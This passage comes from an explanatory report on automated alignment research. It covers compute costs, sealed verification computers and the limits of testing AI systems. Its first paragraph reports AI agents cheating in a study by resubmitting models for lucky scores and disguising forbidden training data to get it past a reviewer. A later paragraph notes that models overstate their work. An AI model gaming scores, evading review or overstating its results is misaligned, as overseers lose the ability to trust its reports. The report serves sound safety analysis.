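Using agents also requires new monitoring. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck, but some agents disguised forbidden training data to get it past a reviewer. None of the methods the study reported was one of these cheats. A more determined agent might be harder to catch.

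#### Preparation before a deadline

Work done early adds no delay, even if it takes months, so *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* recommends starting work on automated alignment research as early as possible. Leike described a limit of the second kind for money. He argued that if researchers need to find a lasting solution only once, they need to be able to pay for it before it is too late, and a lower price matters little as long as they can.

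Early work risks preparing for the wrong danger. A developer that does not know whether its next model will need filtered data could train two versions, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. If pretraining takes a fifth of its compute, the second version adds 20 per cent to the total, or about 26 days of lead by the Institute for Progress's figures. Training only one version and accepting a one in seven chance of a six-month wait has about the same expected loss. A developer that puts the chance higher than one in seven should train both, if it has the chips.

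#### Compute for secrecy

A state can also use extra compute to reveal less, for example by having a sealed computer repeat random parts of a training run and output only yes or no.

This could make technique C acceptable. Suppose the state replaces the foreign inspectors with a sealed computer that repeats 3 per cent of the training and takes six days. Technique C would then use about 4 per cent extra compute and take 13 days, both within the limits. Whether it meets the third limit depends on how that limit is worded. The rival has to examine the sealed computer before it will trust the answer, so a ban on any foreign access would still rule the technique out, but a ban on revealing models or data might not.

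### Evidence that takes time to appear

More chips help a developer find rare failures, but not failures that take a long time to appear. If 3,000 copies of a model each work for a day without a failure, and the runs are independent, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that a copy's chance of failing in a day is below one in 1,000. But these runs would not reveal a failure that appears only after a month of continuous work.

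Chen and colleagues see this as a limit on their own method. Their agents could try so many ideas because each trial took half an hour. Five agents shared about 150 methods, so each went through about 30 rounds. If each trial took three days, 30 rounds would take 90 days. A developer could test all 150 methods at once and finish in three days, but then no agent could learn from an earlier result. Learning from other results seems to matter. When the team stopped the agents from reading one another's results in one experiment on flattery, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23 to 17 per cent. This was a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

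The team suggests training a model to predict which ideas will work, so that developers run long trials only for the most promising ones. That would save time on choosing a method, but the final method would still need its own long trial.

Some evidence may be unobtainable however much a state spends. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that nobody can safely put a very capable AI system in a position to cause great harm just to see what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the system itself. If they judge wrongly, the first clear sign might be a catastrophe, whereas in most sciences later results would expose the mistake.

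More research does not necessarily solve this, because the results may share the same flaw. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it in about 0.03 per cent of cases, but if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it 20 per cent of the time. A developer that wrongly assumed the errors were independent could therefore underestimate the chance of all five tests missing a dangerous model by a factor of more than 600.

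Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make this worse. Copies of one model share their training and therefore their blind spots. Training also rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people fail to notice. This could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues rely mainly on reasoning, with some examples of current models overstating their work, and do not estimate how often such errors would occur.

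It leaves room for Anthropic's results. Chen and colleagues chose problems that tests can already measure, and they say their findings may not carry over to research that is hard to judge. The two papers differ more in emphasis than in substance. The important question for a state is how much of the remaining danger lies in behaviour that a short test can detect. The state can use chips to save weeks on that part, but the rest may need time for people to check the reasoning and for problems to appear.

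If most of Technique B's eight weeks went on research that agents could do, more compute might bring it within a state's two-week limit. But compute cannot shorten the eight weeks if their purpose is to observe how the model behaves over that time.
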